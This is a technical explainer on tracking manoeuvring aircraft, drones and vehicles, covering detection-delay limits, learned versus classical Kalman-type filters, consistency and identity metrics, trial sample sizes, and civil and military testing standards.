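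A tracker's readings are its innovations, each divided by its standard deviation. They average zero in straight flight. If a manoeuvre shifts the average by d standard deviations, I = d²/2, so a steady shift of two standard deviations gives I = 2. Each scan, with reading x, then adds 2x − 2 to the total, an average of −2 before the turn and +2 after it. With one false alarm per 1,000 scans, ln(g) is 6.9, and the minimum delay is about 3.5 scans (6.9/2), or 14 seconds at 4 seconds per scan. The formula is exact only as g grows without limit, but the error here is small, since a standard approximation for CuSum's actual delay gives 3.3 scans.

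The tight airliner filter would eventually show a shift of this size in a gentle turn of about half a degree per second, which is an acceleration of about 1 m/s². The table compares the limit with a simpler test that checks each scan separately and has the same false-alarm rate.

| Steady shift | Minimum delay | Average delay, each scan tested alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 standard deviation | 13.8 scans (55 s) | 55 scans (218 s) |
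| 2 standard deviations | 3.5 scans (14 s) | 7.3 scans (29 s) |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.5 scans (6 s) | 2.2 scans (9 s) |

Adding up evidence across readings matters most when the change is small. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation took around 500 readings to detect, even with a procedure that is optimal for its model. At 4 seconds per scan, that is more than half an hour.

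The single-scan test detects a hard turn about as quickly as any test can. When the airliner turns at 3 degrees per second, the tight filter's innovations on the first three scans are 0.8, 2.7 and 5.1 standard deviations. Adding up half the square of each gives average cumulative evidence of 0.3, 4.0 and 17, and detection requires 6.9. So even an ideal detector would typically detect the turn on the third scan, as the single-scan test and the IMM filter did. A better algorithm can't shorten this delay much, but a faster or more precise radar can, because it supplies more information per second.

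Reducing false alarms adds fairly little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of g. One false alarm per 1,000 scans is one every 67 minutes on a single track, but one every 40 seconds across 100 tracks. Returning the whole display to one every 67 minutes requires a g of 100,000 on each track, which raises the minimum delay for the two-sigma shift from 3.5 scans to 5.8, or 23 seconds.

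These delays are averages, and some turns take much longer to notice. Huang and Veeravalli (2025) define latency as the delay that a procedure exceeds with no more than a chosen small probability, which is closer to what someone with a deadline needs to know. They derive a lower bound on latency for every procedure that limits the chance of any false alarm within a fixed period. For the two-sigma shift, a random-walk approximation suggests that CuSum raises the alarm by the third scan about half the time, but takes six or seven scans, or 24 to 28 seconds, to do so 95% of the time.

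The formula also assumes that the observer knows both densities exactly. Ram and Ramdas (2026) study the case in which the observer knows only a set of possibilities for each. I is then the distance from the new behaviour to the nearest behaviour that still counts as normal. For example, if a slightly misaligned radar can shift the innovations by up to half a standard deviation in ordinary straight flight, a shift of two standard deviations is only 1.5 standard deviations away from normal. I falls from 2 to 1.1, and the minimum delay rises from 3.5 scans to about 6. If the new behaviour lies inside the normal set, I is zero and no procedure can detect the change at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

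### Where could the object be by now?

The remaining limit uses no probabilities at all. If an object was at a known place with a known velocity t seconds ago, and it can accelerate at up to a in any direction, then it is now within

at²/2

of the place where a straight-line prediction puts it. It could be anywhere in that region. For the airliner's turn, with a at 6.5 m/s² (6.545 before rounding), the radius is 471 metres after 12 seconds, which is the length of a three-scan gap. The same formula applies to a car that brakes at 8 m/s² while a lorry hides it from a driverless car's sensors. After one second it is 4 metres short of its predicted position.

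No filter can shrink this region without a new detection. *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* states that the control input is unobservable in tracking, so a tracker has to estimate it or allow for it. A filter uses its motion model to assign higher probability to some parts of the region than to others. The table compares the reachable distance with three standard deviations of the position error that each airliner filter computes when it coasts.

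| Time since last detection | Reachable distance | Tight filter | Loose filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 s | 52 m | 131 m | 324 m |
| 8 s | 209 m | 170 m | 624 m |
| 12 s | 471 m | 217 m | 994 m |
| 24 s | 1,885 m | 384 m | 2,412 m |

After two scans without a detection, the airliner could already be outside the area where the tight filter predicts it will almost certainly be. The loose filter's area covers the whole reachable distance throughout, but it is two kilometres across after 12 seconds.

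The calculation is deliberately cautious, because an airliner can't speed up or slow down nearly as hard as it can turn and so can reach only part of the circle. The limit is still realistic for sideways movement, since a constant-speed turn lasting the full 12 seconds leaves the aircraft 466 metres from the prediction. Uncertainty about the starting point makes the true region larger, and the tight filter's velocity error of 3.5 m/s adds about 42 metres over 12 seconds.

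How far an object can stray from its predicted position in a given time depends on a, its maximum acceleration. That maximum depends on the type of object, which a track doesn't establish. It is easy to bound for an airliner. A fighter in the 5.6-g turn that Genovese simulated could be about 4 kilometres from its predicted position after the same 12 seconds, so a system that has mistaken the type will search an area that is far too small or far too large.

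Prediction has the same limit, because there are no detections yet of where the target will be. A system that acts on a predicted position 12 seconds ahead has the same 471 metres of possible error, even if the radar detected the aircraft a moment ago.

A new detection ends the gap only if it comes from the same aircraft. The area where that aircraft could be grows with the fourth power of time, from 0.7 square kilometres after 12 seconds to 11 after 24. Any aircraft the radar detects there could be the one that disappeared, and the tracker has to choose among them with less information than it had before the gap.

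## Do learned trackers cope better with manoeuvres?

A learned tracker can improve the motion model. Engineers normally choose a few models and a process noise by hand, but a neural network, a program whose many internal numbers are set by training on examples, can learn how targets typically move. A learned tracker still works from the same detections as any other, so it can't locate a hidden aircraft or detect a turn before there is evidence of one.

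Learned trackers do better in most published tests. But most of these tests are simulations in which the same program generates the training and test flights, and several compare a trained network with a poorly tuned Kalman filter. There is less evidence on unfamiliar manoeuvres, and it is less favourable to learned trackers.

### Replacing the filter, or part of it

The most direct design replaces the whole filter with a network that estimates position and velocity from a series of detections. The network may be recurrent, carrying a memory from one detection to the next, or a Transformer, which compares all the detections in a stretch of history with one another. Neither needs a motion model, but both must learn basic physics from examples, including how velocity relates to position.

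*Filtering Jump Markov Systems with Partially Known Dynamics* (Stamatelis and Alexandropoulos, 2025) tested such networks on simulated targets that switch between motions. When the target alternated between straight flight and turns, a Transformer did worse than both an IMM filter and smaller recurrent networks, although it was trained on 100,000 sequences and the recurrent networks on 40,000. When the target's acceleration depended on its position, the networks that replaced the filter did much worse than the classical filters.

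A second design keeps the Kalman filter but replaces the calculation of its gain. KalmanNet, published in 2022, predicts and calculates innovations like an ordinary Kalman filter, but a recurrent network supplies the gain. Stamatelis and Alexandropoulos added a second network that estimates the probability of each motion model, so the designer doesn't have to guess the switching probabilities. Their hybrid beat the IMM filter and all the networks that replaced the filter. Its mean squared error was only 8 to 12% lower than plain KalmanNet's in the test with position-dependent acceleration, but KalmanNet failed completely on a 2,000-step test with four kinds of motion because it had a model for only one of them.

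*IMMNet* has a similar structure. It runs four KalmanNets in parallel, one each for constant velocity, constant acceleration, and turns in each direction, and a Transformer weights their estimates. Several years ago, in *Maneuvering Target Tracking using the Autoencoder-Interacting Multiple Model Filter*, Vedula, Weiss and colleagues also combined learned components with an IMM filter. They placed the filter between a learned stage that transforms the detections and another that converts the filter's output back.

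Camera trackers use a third design, which combines a learned detector with an association step. They have different problems, covered at the end of this section.

### One hybrid, step by step

Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026), in *Unscented KalmanNet*, start from the unscented Kalman filter (UKF), a version for curved motion and for sensors that measure distance and angle. The UKF moves a small set of points through the motion model and calculates the new covariance from their spread. For a state of five numbers, it uses eleven points. Two networks, NoiseNet and GainNet, adjust the filter at each scan:

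1. NoiseNet takes the previous detection, innovation and estimate, and sets the process noise for the next prediction. It can scale each variance from a tenth to fifty times the engineers' setting.
2. The filter moves the eleven points through the motion model and adds the process noise.
3. NoiseNet takes the new detection and sets the assumed radar error, within the same limits.
4. The filter calculates its ordinary gain K, and GainNet adds a correction D. A fixed cap, proportional to the size of K, limits the correction.
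5. The filter moves the estimate by (K + D)n, where n is the innovation. For one coordinate, the stated variance becomes P + D²S, where P is the variance the filter would otherwise state and S is the variance of the innovation.

Before training, both networks leave the filter unchanged, so it starts as an ordinary UKF. Because of the last step, GainNet's correction can only increase the stated uncertainty.

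The limits on the corrections prevent erratic behaviour, but they also restrict how quickly the filter can respond. Suppose the tight airliner filter had a NoiseNet that responded to the 181-metre innovation on the second scan of the turn with the largest increase allowed, raising s_a from 0.5 to about 3.5 m/s². The gate on the third scan would grow only from 199 to 216 metres, while the detection would be 336 metres from the prediction. The filter would keep the aircraft only if it had also moved its estimate much further towards the second detection.

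Training uses simulated flights whose true paths are known. It penalises errors in the estimate and, separately, stated variances that don't match those errors. For an error e and a stated variance P, the second penalty is roughly

ln P + e²/P.

Averaged over many cases, this score is lowest when P equals the average squared error. If the real error is 100 metres, a filter that estimates its error at 100 metres scores 10.2. An estimate of 33 metres scores 16.2 and one of 300 metres scores 11.5, so the penalty is much larger for overconfidence than for excessive caution. The version used in training reduces the penalty for extreme errors.

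### How good were the classical filters?

Ko and Shafieezadeh simulated a target moving at 15 to 35 m/s and making turns that the filters' motion model did not predict. One radar reading in ten contained a large error. Across all five state variables, their filter's error was 26% lower than the plain UKF's, while KalmanNet did worse than the UKF.

KalmanNet had learned to follow the radar almost exactly. On scans without a false reading, its position error was 53 metres, against 90 for the UKF and 74 for the new filter. On scans with a false reading, its error was 355 metres, the same as that of the raw radar. The new filter's main advantage was that it resisted false readings, which limited its error on those scans to 93 metres.

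On clean scans, the raw radar readings, with an error of 52 metres, were also more accurate than both the UKF and the new filter, which suggests that neither filter was well matched to the turns. The UKF's process noise was deliberately set too low, with variances a quarter to half of the true values, so the test doesn't show how the new filter would compare with a well-tuned UKF.

The comparison in *IMMNet* has a similar weakness. It used 100,000 simulated flights at up to 20 nautical miles from a radar, each lasting 400 seconds and changing motion twice. The strongest of three IMM baselines assumed a radar error of 4 metres, although the real error varied from 1 to 7 metres. It also assumed a target changes motion every five updates on average.

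IMMNet's average error of 0.29 metres is surprisingly small. With one report a second, a radar error of 4 metres and random accelerations of 0.2 m/s², the bound from the previous section is about 2.1 metres. Even the best IMM filter's error, 1.32 metres, was below that. The simulated flights were probably smoother, or the reports more frequent, than in this calculation.

A neural tracker that beats a Kalman filter can lose to it once the Kalman filter is tuned. In *Optimization or Architecture* (2023), Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor built a neural filter for a simulated Doppler radar, which measures velocity along the line of sight as well as position. The neural filter beat a Kalman filter whose noise settings came from the measured spread of the errors, which is standard practice. They then tuned the Kalman filter's settings to minimise its tracking error, using the same flights and the same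 kind of training. The tuned Kalman filter beat the neural filter, even though it still assumed constant velocity.

Setting a Kalman filter's noise parameters to the measured noise is best only if the filter's assumptions hold, and a turning target violates them. Greenberg and colleagues list ten earlier studies that trained a network but did not tune the Kalman filter in the same way. They argue only that such experiments can't show how much the network contributes. Their own network was one particular design, and a better one might have beaten the tuned filter.

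### Recorded driving data

The early hybrids had trouble with real sensor data. In *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation* (2024), KalmanNet trained on recorded car radar data was less accurate, less stable and more uncertain than an IMM filter.

Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026) then adapted the method at Mercedes-Benz in *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet*. Their version has separate learned parts for lidar, camera and radar, and another network that adjusts the filter to the object's type and motion. They tested it on lidar and camera data from nuScenes and on recordings from Delft in the Netherlands. The two classical baselines were a UKF tracker with several motion models and a tracker that adjusted its noise settings as it ran.

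The table compares this test with the two simulated ones.

| Test | Error of learned filter | Error of best classical filter | Settings of the classical filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated aircraft, *IMMNet* | 0.29 m | 1.32 m | fixed radar error, although the real one varied |
| Simulated turning target, Ko and Shafieezadeh | 76 m | 92 m | process noise deliberately too small |
| Recorded traffic (nuScenes), distance ahead, Mehrfard and colleagues | 2.13 m | 4.35 m | not intensively tuned |

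In the driving test, the learned filter halved the average error, but both it and the UKF had a median error of 0.26 metres. The whole gain therefore comes from a minority of cases in which the UKF was badly wrong. Those cases matter most for safety, so the gain is valuable if it holds up, but better tuning of the UKF might also fix them. Mehrfard and colleagues acknowledge that intensive tuning could improve the baselines. In the Delft recordings, the UKF was clearly better at estimating sideways velocity, with an average error of 0.34 m/s against 0.57 m/s for the learned filter.

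The test also left out wrong associations. The lidar detections came from hand-drawn boxes around each object, and each sequence followed one known object. The simulated tests above also gave the filter one reading from the right target at each step. These tests all measure how well a network filters, but not how often it loses a target or swaps two targets.

*Hybrid Liquid Neural Network-Random Finite Set Filtering for Robust Maneuvering Object Tracking* (2025) does include clutter. It puts a learned motion model inside a filter that tracks several objects, and reports smaller errors than existing methods during abrupt manoeuvres. It measures error with GOSPA, which combines position errors with missed and false objects but doesn't count swaps of identity between objects.

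### Motions absent from training

How well a trained network tracks depends on its training examples. When a target turns harder than a classical filter's designers expected, the filter lags by an amount they can calculate in advance. No such formula exists for a trained network, so developers have to test it on motion unlike those examples.

Greenberg and colleagues trained on one range of target accelerations and tested on lower and higher ones. The tuned Kalman filter kept its advantage over the network outside the training range. The filter in *IMMNet* was tested only on flights generated by the program that made its training data, so the results don't show how it would handle a weaving target or a turn faster than 10 degrees per second.

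Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*, simulated a target moving along a line and abruptly changed the process noise partway through. KalmanNet had trained only on constant noise. At four levels of sensor noise, its position error was roughly 4 to 44 times that of a Kalman filter that was given the new process noise.

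Their remedy is a second network that monitors the innovations and estimates whether the filter is still reliable. If the filter seems unreliable, it retrains itself to make its innovations smaller, which doesn't require the target's true position. This cut the error to between 1.5 and 4 times that of the fully informed Kalman filter. In a separate test, the adapted network beat a Kalman filter that had kept its old settings, which is the fairer comparison for a surprise manoeuvre. At two of the four noise levels, retraining at every step without the monitor was worse than not retraining.

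Monitoring and retraining only partly answer the objection. Zhang and colleagues say that a major change in the target's motion would probably require another method to identify the new motion, because the innovations depend on the filter's motion model. Retraining also takes several detections, and the tracker might lose a hard-turning aircraft within three. The monitor would probably miss a track swap, because a swap leaves the innovations small.

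A network that outputs only model probabilities also removes a safeguard, because it doesn't supply the sum of likelihoods that can show when none of an IMM filter's models fits. Designers would have to calculate that sum separately.

### Can the stated uncertainty be trusted?

Neither the original KalmanNet nor the filter from Stamatelis and Alexandropoulos calculates a covariance. This does no harm in a test with one target and no clutter, but in a full tracker the gate and the association weights both depend on the variance of the innovation, so designers would need another source for it.

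Later designs restore the covariance. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) reports that its filter stayed close to the accuracy of the best possible Kalman filter at a level of measurement noise it hadn't trained on. But the learned covariances did not always match the actual errors.

*Schur-Neural KF* (2026) addresses part of the problem by restricting what the network can change. A Kalman filter calculates its gain and its new variance from three quantities: the predicted variance P′, the innovation variance S, and the covariance C between the state and the measurement. For one coordinate, these are consistent only if C² is no larger than P′S. Otherwise the new variance, P′ − C²/S, would be negative. The network adjusts C and S only in ways that satisfy this condition, so the new covariance is always mathematically valid, though it can still be far too small.

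Ko and Shafieezadeh trained a filter to produce calibrated uncertainty estimates. They used recordings of eleven indoor drone-racing flights, training on ten and testing on the other, in rotation. The region meant to contain the true state 95% of the time did so 91% of the time, compared with 3% for the plain UKF. The figure was 54% for Bayesian KalmanNet, which estimates uncertainty by sampling many versions of the network. The filter was estimating the drone's own motion from its onboard sensors, so the result doesn't show that a radar or camera on the ground could follow such a drone equally well.

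The results on driving data are more mixed. In Mehrfard and colleagues' tests on nuScenes, position errors should have fallen within the expected range 90% of the time, but they did so 60% of the time for the learned filter and 37% for the UKF.

The learned filter's uncertainty estimates were also too large for most objects and much too small for a minority. The squared position error, divided by the estimated variance, should average 2 and have a median of 1.4. The median was 0.44, but the average was 4.5, even without the worst 5% of cases.

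Calibration training makes a filter's stated uncertainty correct on average for flights like those in the training set. Rare manoeuvres have little effect on that average, just as they have little effect on the posterior Cramér-Rao bound, so a filter could pass a calibration test and still be overconfident when a target makes a rare manoeuvre.

### Small, fast and hidden objects on camera

In a camera tracker, the learned detector draws a box around each object in each frame. The tracker matches new boxes to predicted ones, usually by their overlap, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For two equal square boxes of width w, one shifted sideways by d, the overlap is

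(w − d)/(w + d).

Suppose a camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels and it records 30 frames a second. A pedestrian half a metre wide, 10 metres away and walking at 1.5 m/s, is 50 pixels wide and moves 5 pixels per frame, so the pedestrian's boxes in successive frames overlap by 82% (intersection over union). A drone 0.3 metres wide, 100 metres away and flying at 15 m/s, also moves 5 pixels per frame but is only 3 pixels wide. Its boxes don't overlap at all, so a tracker that matches by overlap loses it immediately unless it predicts the motion well.

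Between frames, manoeuvres are a minor problem, because even a 1-g turn moves the drone only about half a centimetre from its predicted position in a thirtieth of a second. The camera's own movement matters more, because a one-degree turn shifts the whole picture by about 17 pixels, nearly six times the width of the drone. A tracker on a moving car or drone has to estimate this shift, for example from the background, and correct for it.

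Gaps in detection are harder to handle. If the same drone passes behind a tree for half a second, a 1-g turn can put it 1.2 metres from the prediction, or four times its width. After a full second the error could reach 4.9 metres, or 16 times its width. Gaps are also likely, because a detector has little to recognise in an object three pixels wide. Some trackers match appearance as well as position, which helps to recover a pedestrian in a red coat but not to distinguish two drones of the same model.

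A turn towards the camera is hard to detect for another reason. Mehrfard and colleagues note that camera detectors usually measure sideways position very well but distance poorly. If the drone turned to fly straight at the camera, it would get 15 metres closer in a second, but its image would grow only from 3 to about 3.5 pixels.

A learned motion model helps most when hidden objects behave predictably. A car behind a lorry usually stays in its lane, and a network can learn this from recorded traffic. A drone in open sky has no lane to follow, so past flights are much less useful for predicting where it will reappear.

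An opponent can also deceive a learned detector, so good results on ordinary footage don't establish how well it will perform against someone trying to mislead it.

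## How is a tracker's reliability measured and shown?

A tracker in use has no access to an aircraft's true position, so it can only check whether new detections fall where it predicted. Evaluators who know the true position, from a simulation or a GPS recorder on the aircraft, can also measure the track's position error and check whether it followed the right aircraft.

### What the tracker can check while running

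The running check uses the normalised innovation squared (NIS), n²/S, which some trackers already use to detect manoeuvres. If the filter's assumptions hold, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution (the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables) with mean m, the number of coordinates the radar measures. A single value is too noisy to judge a filter by. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) describes averaging the NIS over a sliding window of K scans. Under the same assumptions, K times that average follows a chi-square distribution with Km degrees of freedom, which gives upper and lower limits for the average in any window.

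Over ten scans of one coordinate, the average should lie between 0.32 and 2.05 in 95% of windows. A higher average suggests that the filter is overconfident, and a lower one that it is too cautious. The loose airliner filter (s_a = 5 m/s²) averages about 0.6 in straight flight. A ten-scan test would usually not detect this excess caution, but a 50-scan test, which has a lower limit of 0.65, often would.

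Averaging makes the check slow to respond when an aircraft turns hard. For the tight filter (s_a = 0.5 m/s²), the average over eight ordinary scans and the first two scans of the turn is about 1.8, which is still within the limits. The third detection of the turn falls outside the gate, so it never enters the average.

The gate also distorts the check more generally. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that the usual chi-square reading is not valid for detections the gate has accepted, because the gate removes the largest innovations. With a gate at three standard deviations, this hardly matters for a well-tuned filter, whose average falls from 1 to 0.97, but it matters a lot for a badly tuned one. If the real innovations scatter twice as widely as the filter predicts, the average should be 4, but the accepted detections average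 only 2.2. If they scatter five times as widely, it should be 25, but the accepted detections average 2.9. The rejection rate is a better warning here, since the gate rejects 13% of genuine detections when the scatter is twice as wide and 55% when it is five times as wide.

A track on the wrong object can pass the NIS test indefinitely. After a swap, each track's velocity estimate soon matches its new aircraft, the detections fall close to the predictions, and the NIS averages 1 again. The test may also miss the swap itself. If two airliners at 125 m/s cross on courses 10 degrees apart, the first detection from the wrong aircraft is only about 88 metres from the tight filter's prediction, or 1.3 standard deviations.

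Researchers have proposed other running checks, many based on the NIS. *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022) reviews several, including one for nonlinear filters that reportedly works better in offline evaluation and mostly detects noise settings that are too small.

### Checks that need the true position

When the target's true position is known, evaluators can use the NIS's counterpart, the normalised estimation error squared (NEES). For one coordinate it is e²/P, where e is the actual error and P is the variance the filter reports. Like the NIS, it follows a chi-square distribution if the filter is well tuned. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that evaluators can compute it only in simulation or with an external validation system. *Weak in the NEES?*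 (2018) describes the usual procedure, in which evaluators simulate many flights, average the NEES across them at each moment, and call the filter inconsistent if the average falls outside the chi-square limits.

When the tight filter's tracker dropped the turning airliner, the filter's estimated error was about 89 metres and the actual error was 1.6 kilometres, so the NEES was over 300 when it should average 1. The NIS could not be updated because the gate had accepted no measurements since the second scan. The ordinary root-mean-square error would also have been large, but it does not account for the filter's estimated uncertainty, as *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) points out.

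*Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (2024) points out that the NEES penalises overconfidence and excessive caution unequally. A filter scores 4 if it states half its real error and 0.25 if it states double. If it states double its real error on four tracks in five and half on the fifth, its average NEES is exactly 1, the ideal score. Evaluators therefore need the spread of the scores as well as the average.

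Neither statistic deals with identity. For that, evaluators compare the track numbers with the true objects:

- Purity is the share of a track's detections that came from the object it mostly followed.
- Completeness is the share of an object's time in view during which some track followed it.
- Identity switches are the number of times the track number attached to an object changes.

Two widely used scores combine several kinds of error. Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016), in *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric*, introduced GOSPA, which pairs tracks with targets in the way that gives the lowest total cost. In its most common form it is

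GOSPA = √(Σd² + (c²/2)(missed targets + false tracks)),

where d is the distance between a track and its target, and c is a cut-off chosen by the evaluator. *Non-Myopic Sensor Control for Target Search and Track* (2023) explains that the score splits cleanly into position error, missed targets and false tracks only with this penalty of c²/2.

The value of c determines how much a lost track raises the score. Suppose a tracker follows 20 aircraft with an error of 30 metres each, which gives a score of 134 metres. If one track then strays 1.6 kilometres, it counts as one missed target and one false track. The score rises to about 1,009 metres if c is 1,000 metres, but only to 239 metres if c is 200 metres.

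HOTA, which researchers use mainly for camera trackers, does include identity. *HOTA* (2020) presented it as a balance between finding objects and keeping their identities. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022) gives the formulas. For each match between a track and an object,

A = TPA/(TPA + FNA + FPA),

where TPA is the number of frames in which that track and that object match, FNA is the number of other frames containing the object, and FPA is the number of other frames containing the track. The score is then

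HOTA = √(ΣA/(matches + missed objects + false detections)),

averaged over 19 settings for how closely a track must fit an object to count as a match.

The table applies these measures to two aircraft that a tracker follows for 100 scans, without any position error, and swaps once.

| | No swap | Swap halfway | Swap two scans before the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position error and GOSPA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
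| Purity of each track | 100% | 50% | 98% |
| Completeness | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Identity switches | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| HOTA | 1 | 0.58 | 0.97 |

HOTA penalises the late swap only lightly because the labels were right for most of the recording. But the late swap is just as harmful as the early one for a system about to act on the track, because the system would act on whichever aircraft the track is on at the end. Neither swap affects GOSPA or completeness. Of the measures that are affected, only the count of identity switches scores the two swaps equally.

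### How an average hides a lost track

Suppose two trackers follow the same ten flights for 100 scans each. Tracker A's error is 43 metres on every scan. Tracker B's error is 30 metres on all but four scans. On one flight the aircraft turns and tracker B's track coasts for those four scans, as the tight filter's did, with errors of 333, 662, 1,085 and 1,596 metres. A new track then replaces it, with an error of 30 metres.

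| | Tracker A | Tracker B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean error | 43 m | 34 m |
| Median error | 43 m | 30 m |
| Root-mean-square error | 43 m | 72 m |
| Largest error | 43 m | 1,596 m |
| Flights with a lost track | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

B is the better tracker by mean or median error. The root-mean-square error gives more weight to large errors and reverses the order, but only because losses are so common in this small sample. If B follows another 90 flights without a loss, its root-mean-square error falls to 36 metres and B is better on that measure too. Counting lost tracks and reporting them separately from accuracy avoids this problem.

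### How many trials does a claim need?

A reliable tracker loses few targets, so a test may record no losses at all. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

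To show that a tracker loses fewer than one track in 1,000, an evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a loss. One loss raises the required number of trials to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. Tracker A's ten flights without a loss are compatible with a loss rate as high as 26%, so they don't establish that A is more reliable than B.

The trials must also be independent. A thousand scans from ten flights count as roughly ten trials of whether a track survives, because scans from one flight share an aircraft, weather and radar coverage.

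Not everyone accepts the rule as a guide to decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", meaning that evaluators should combine the trials with what they already know. This can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If an earlier version of the tracker completed 2,000 comparable trials without a loss, and the changes since then are minor, 1,000 more may be enough. For military systems, much of the prior knowledge comes from simulation, so its reliability depends on how realistic the simulated targets are.

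### The civil standard

EUROCONTROL's surveillance performance specification shows how well reliability can be measured in good conditions. EASA, the European aviation regulator, recommends in *AMC and GM to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1207/2011* (2020) that systems supporting separations of three or five nautical miles meet this specification. *Required Surveillance Performance for reduced minimal-pair arrival separations* (Groskreutz and Muñoz Dominguez, 2015) lists the figures from the specification's 2012 edition, some mandatory and some only recommended.

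| | 5-mile separation | 3-mile separation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest update interval | 8 s | 5 s |
| Intervals with a position update, per flight | at least 97% | at least 97% |
| Root-mean-square position error, per flight | at most 500 m | at most 300 m |
| Missed positions that belong to long gaps | at most 0.5% | at most 0.5% |
| Reports with the wrong aircraft identity | at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% |
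| Reports in runs of large errors in one direction (recommended) | at most 0.03% | at most 0.03% |
| Speed error, straight flight and turns (recommended) | 4 and 8 m/s | 4 and 8 m/s |
| Critical failures of the system, per hour (recommended) | at most 2.5 in 100,000 | at most 2.5 in 100,000 |

A gap counts as long if it exceeds three update intervals plus a 10% margin. The recommended continuity figure allows about one critical failure every 40,000 hours, or four and a half years of continuous operation.

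Several requirements are needed because each one misses some failures. Tracker B's bad flight has a root-mean-square error of 209 metres, so it would pass the 300-metre limit despite the lost track. It would fail the update requirement, with 96 good intervals out of 100, unless the evaluator counts coasted positions as updates. SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking's *Final Technical Specifications for PJ.14-W2-84f TRL6 Surveillance Performance Monitoring* (2022), which describes software for checking compliance with a later edition, leaves the treatment of coasted positions to local procedures.

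That software counts a reported position as false if it is more than 2,100 metres from the true one where the separation is five miles, or more than 1,690 metres where it is three miles. The accuracy calculation leaves out false reports. This is reasonable, because one wild report would otherwise dominate the average, and each false report also counts as a missed update. But it means the accuracy figure covers only the reports that were roughly right.

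The true positions can come from GPS recordings, simulation, another tracker or a reconstruction from the same sensors that feed the tracker under test. Reconstruction is cheap and works on ordinary traffic, but a misaligned radar could shift both the track and the reference, which would hide part of the error.

Alford ranks ordinary traffic above flight trials and injected test targets as evidence of a tracker's reliability, because it fully represents operational conditions. An assessment should cover at least 36,000 measurement intervals, or 80 hours of flight at eight seconds per interval. The standard's minimum sample sizes were chosen so that a system that falls short has a 10% chance of appearing to pass. Providers repeat the assessment periodically and after any significant change, and New Zealand's provider runs a report every day.

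That sample is large enough to check a 97% update rate, but not to measure rare losses. If each flight contributes 100 intervals, the sample contains 360 flights, and a tracker that loses one track in 1,000 would show no losses in about 70% of such samples. Combining daily reports eventually gives enough flights to detect these losses.

The standard covers mainly cooperative aircraft, which carry working transponders and follow the rules. Meeting it does not prove that an operation is safe, so providers must show that in a separate local assessment. EUROCAE's *ED-322* (2023) deals with detecting uncooperative drones near airports. EUROCONTROL put a proposed second edition of its own specification out for consultation until 26 August 2026.

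### Opponents who adapt

The three-over-n rule, like the floor under the average error, applies only to flights that resemble the ones behind the calculation. Suppose a certain manoeuvre makes a tracker lose its target half the time, and one trial flight in 1,000 includes it. The loss rate in trials is then one in 2,000, and a series of 3,000 trials has a 22% chance of having no losses. The claim of fewer than one loss in 1,000 would be true for flights like those in the trials. Against an opponent who discovered the weakness and used it every time, the tracker would lose half its targets.

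Scripted trials make this worse because their planners choose the routes, speeds and number of targets in advance, usually from what they already know about the threat. Repeating the same script increases the sample size without adding new behaviour.

One improvement is to test each kind of target and manoeuvre separately and report the worst result instead of the average. Showing a loss rate below 1% takes about 300 trials with no losses, so testing 20 conditions would take about 6,000, and an opponent could still find one that wasn't tested. Another improvement is to let a team of testers act as the opponent and change tactics after seeing the results. That probably finds weaknesses faster, but the trials are no longer independent samples from a fixed population, so the three-over-n limit doesn't apply to them.

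### What is public about military testing

Most public evidence on military trackers concerns what a system did on particular occasions. For example, *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* (Sherman, 2025) reports that US soldiers intercepted two manoeuvring cruise missiles on 2 October 2025 in an operational test of IBCS, the Army's air-defence command system. Taken alone, two successes in two attempts would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%, though the Army has other evidence.

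The fullest regular account comes from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* in March 2026. The report's article on the national network of missile defences, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, lists 22 test events between October 2024 and September 2025, and DOT&E observed five of them. In one, in March 2025, the Navy and the Missile Defense Agency used a ship-based system to detect and track a manoeuvring hypersonic target, then simulated firing at it.

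DOT&E writes that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a specific new capability rather than for operational realism. It also reports that tests have covered a limited variety of countermeasures and raid sizes, and that adversaries develop threats faster than the agency develops test targets and models to represent them. It recommends targets with adjustable characteristics, so testers can explore variations quickly. Such targets would widen the range of behaviour tested, though testers would still choose which variations to try.

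Simulation is supposed to fill the gap left by the small number of live tests. Before relying on a simulation, testers need independent accreditation, a formal judgement that it is good enough for the purpose. DOT&E says accreditation has sped up but significant gaps remain, including the lack of an accredited model for Patriot, the Army's main air-defence missile system. The agency also stopped funding a detailed simulation of the whole network in fiscal year 2024, and DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the network's effectiveness without one.

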